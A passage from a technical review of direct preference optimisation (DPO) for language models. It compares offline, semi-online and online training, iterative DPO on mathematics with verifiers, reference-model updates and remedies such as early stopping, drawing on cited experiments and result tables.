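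The experiment is too noisy to establish this. Continuations generated from one SFT model with 20 random seeds had scores with a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain. Each run's reported score also came from its best epoch on only 12 development sonnets. If each epoch's score had the same random variation, the best of eight equally good epochs would beat their average by about 0.4. The larger set also had to include rejected continuations closer to the original than the single worst one, so the quality gap was smaller.

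Even on tasks with a verifier, the number of distinct prompts is a better measure of a dataset's size than the number of pairs, because pairing every right solution to a problem with every wrong one adds many pairs but no new prompts. Reusing prompts is not always harmful. Pang and colleagues made 10 pairs per GSM8K problem and still improved accuracy, though they had about 7,500 problems.

### Replacing the pairs during training

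Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much the age of the pairs matters. Their system keeps two copies of the model, one that generates responses and one that is trained. It copies the trained weights into the generating model every *s* updates, where *s* is the synchronisation interval. With *s* = 1, every response comes from the current model and training is fully online. With *s* = 100, which they call semi-online, the responses can be up to 100 updates out of date. In offline training, the generating model never changes.

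All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used competition-style problems from the NuminaMath collection. A verifier checked the final answers. For each problem, DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response, each chosen at random, with β = 0.1. The comparison also included the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 solutions per problem.

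| Training | Interval *s* | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | No synchronisation | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO trailed online DPO by 5.0 points on MATH-500, 3.2 on the NuminaMath test set and 4.1 on AMC, and improved on the starting model by roughly half as much. The NuminaMath figure is the most reliable because that test has 1,980 problems, while AMC has 40. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, with online DPO slightly ahead on the two larger tests and slightly behind on AMC.

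Fully online training had no clear advantage over generating new responses every 100 updates. At 64 problems per update, training can cover about 6,400 problems between rounds of generation. This makes the method much more practical, because many machines can generate the responses in parallel while training continues.

In the mathematics experiments, the runs differed in their reference models as well as in how fresh their responses were. Online and semi-online DPO updated the reference model at each synchronisation, while offline DPO kept the original. Each update resets every margin to zero and lets the model move further. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, work out the effect for the ideal solution shared by DPO and reinforcement learning. If each round of training reaches its optimum, *T* rounds, each with a new reference,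 are equivalent to one round with β divided by *T*. A model that is right 30% of the time would reach 54% after one round with β = 1, and 98% after five.

Regularly updating the reference model during training can improve results substantially. Zhang and Zhang's method is a form of reinforcement learning that, like DPO, compares responses by how far their log-probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.6% with regular updates to the reference and 33.0% with a fixed one.

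Lanchantin and colleagues also tried online DPO with a fixed reference on mathematics. The model's solutions became excessively short, and its score on validation problems fell. At the start of training, its shorter responses were more likely to be correct, so it could easily widen the margin by favouring short ones. When the researchers updated the reference, response length rose gradually instead. They suspect that the split of response lengths into two clusters, one very short and one very long, partly caused the collapse in length, but they did not establish why updating the reference prevents it. Faster training also increased the risk of collapse.

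The offline run's fixed reference may therefore account for some of its deficit. Their chat experiments suggest that fresh responses matter too, because every DPO run in those experiments kept its original reference. On a length-adjusted chat test judged by GPT-4o, the score was 32.0% before training, 39.4% after offline DPO and 62.8% after online DPO. But these runs made about 48 passes over only 1,000 prompts. The offline run reused the same responses on each pass while the online run used new ones, so memorised responses may explain part of this larger gap.

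Adding a likelihood term no longer helped when DPO was online or semi-online and used freshly sampled responses. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the log-probabilities of chosen responses had not fallen much. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, which should be weaker when the current model has recently written the rejected responses itself.

### Iterative DPO with verifiable rewards

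A simpler way to refresh the data is to alternate between sampling and training. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for six rounds in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. In each round, the current model wrote new solutions, a verifier sorted them, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs.

They compared the result with SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, two models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model and on the same number of problems. The averages in the table are in per cent. The last column leaves out AMC and AIME, which have only 40 and 30 problems.

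| Training | Hardware and time | Average of five tests | Average without AMC and AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| Six rounds of DPO | 4 A800 GPUs, under 1 day | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 32 H100 GPUs, 1.5 days | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| PURE-VR | 8 A100 GPUs, 1 day | 47.7 | 52.8 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO matched reinforcement learning with much less computation. The results support this for SimpleRL-Zero, which used 48 GPU-days on faster hardware, compared with at most four for DPO. The support is weaker for PURE-VR, which used about twice as much computation as DPO and scored 3.8 points higher on the three larger tests. DPO had a higher average across all five tests because it solved three more AMC problems and two more AIME problems.

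Performance had almost converged after three rounds, so Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds to get more varied solutions. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, they selected the pairs with a model that scores individual steps, and retrained that model between rounds. The average on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 62.7% after one round, 64.0% after two and 65.8% after three. The first round supplied two-thirds of the gain, as it did in Pang and colleagues' four-round experiment.

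Later rounds add training as well as fresh data, so any improvement may not come from the fresh data alone. Pang and colleagues found that doubling the data in a single round helped much less than running more rounds, which suggests that fresh data mattered.

DPO on a model's own samples also depends on what the model can already do. One round with answer labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.2% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. Tu and colleagues also ran one round on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions, and its average across four tests rose only from 25.4% to 25.7%. They attribute this to the model's lack of habits such as checking and revising its work. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO improved the Instruct version of Llama 3.1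 8B by 6.3 points on MATH-500, so the small gain can't be due to a general limit of Llama 3.1 8B.

### The cost of each remedy

Early stopping is the easiest remedy because it requires only a set of held-out problems and regular accuracy tests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a way to restrain DPO without changing the loss. It limits the damage from unlimited margins and memorisation, but it cannot supply pairs about the model's current mistakes. It therefore keeps the best checkpoint of a fixed-data run without improving it.

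New prompts address memorisation directly. In Feng and Yang's paraphrase task, two passes over the full dataset took about as long as ten passes over a tenth of it, and reached 86.8% accuracy instead of 83.3%. So if labelled problems are already available, using more of them is better than repeating a few. In mathematics, though, every new problem needs a reliable answer, and more problems do not guarantee a better model. Tu and colleagues compared their model, trained on 8,000 questions, with another group's, trained by iterative DPO on 200,000. Theirs averaged 48.2% on the five tests, slightly above the other's 47.0%. The recipes differed in other ways, but fresh responses to old problems evidently help a lot.

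Fresh sampling is the only one of these remedies that corrects outdated mistakes, but its main drawback is the computation needed to generate solutions. Tu and colleagues spent about 70% of each round on sampling, which took 2 to 2.5 hours, compared with one hour for training. One or two extra rounds provide much of the benefit and require a predictable amount of computation. Semi-online training refreshes the data more often, but it needs a system that can generate and train at the same time. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 more for generation.

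Online training has its own problems. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO was often unstable, which they reduced by changing an optimiser setting. In every online and semi-online mathematics run, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell sharply, so its samples became less varied. They added a term to the loss to keep entropy up, but could not hold it steady. When samples are less varied, fewer problems have both right and wrong answers, which leaves fewer pairs for later training.

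For a developer with a fixed set of pairs, it makes sense to use held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training, then sample new pairs from the best checkpoint and use that checkpoint as the new reference model. Fully online training is harder to justify when sampling new pairs every 100 updates works as well.

### Fixed data or the loss

Lanchantin and colleagues' table gives a rough breakdown of why DPO scored lower than reinforcement learning. Offline DPO scored 4.4 points below GRPO on MATH-500 and 2.4 points below it on the NuminaMath test set. Refreshing the responses and the reference while keeping the DPO loss closed both gaps. Switching from the DPO loss to GRPO in online training then lowered the two scores by 0.6 and 0.8 points. In that experiment, essentially all the shortfall came from the fixed data and fixed reference rather than the loss. The results do not separate the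 effect of the responses from that of the reference.

Li reaches a similar ranking, attributing about 9 points to training online rather than offline and about 1 point to the choice of preference loss. The 9-point gap is between online reinforcement learning (58.0%) and offline DPO (49.1%) at 1.5 billion parameters, which differ in both data and loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of online training. At 0.5 billion parameters, the online method scored 1.5 points below DPO. The 1-point figure is too low for some comparisons, since IPO and DPO differed by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters.

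The choice of loss matters more when the data are old. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows this for GRPO, using a model with about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. Each batch of responses was used for 32 updates, so the responses were up to 32 updates old. Some versions of the loss multiplied each term by the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability when sampled. With a limit on this ratio, accuracy was between 52.1% and 53.8%, about the same as the 52.6% with fresh data. Without a limit, or without the ratio, it was 3.5 to 6.3 points lower. Zhang and Zhang likewise found that their method kept its accuracy when the interval between synchronisations grew from 8 to 128 updates, while GRPO's fell.

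Adding a likelihood term to the DPO loss raised accuracy on GSM8K by 11.3 points when Pang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs, but made no difference when Lanchantin and colleagues kept replacing the pairs. Part of what looks like a defect in the DPO loss therefore appears mainly when the data is fixed, and a developer can reduce it by changing either the loss or the data.
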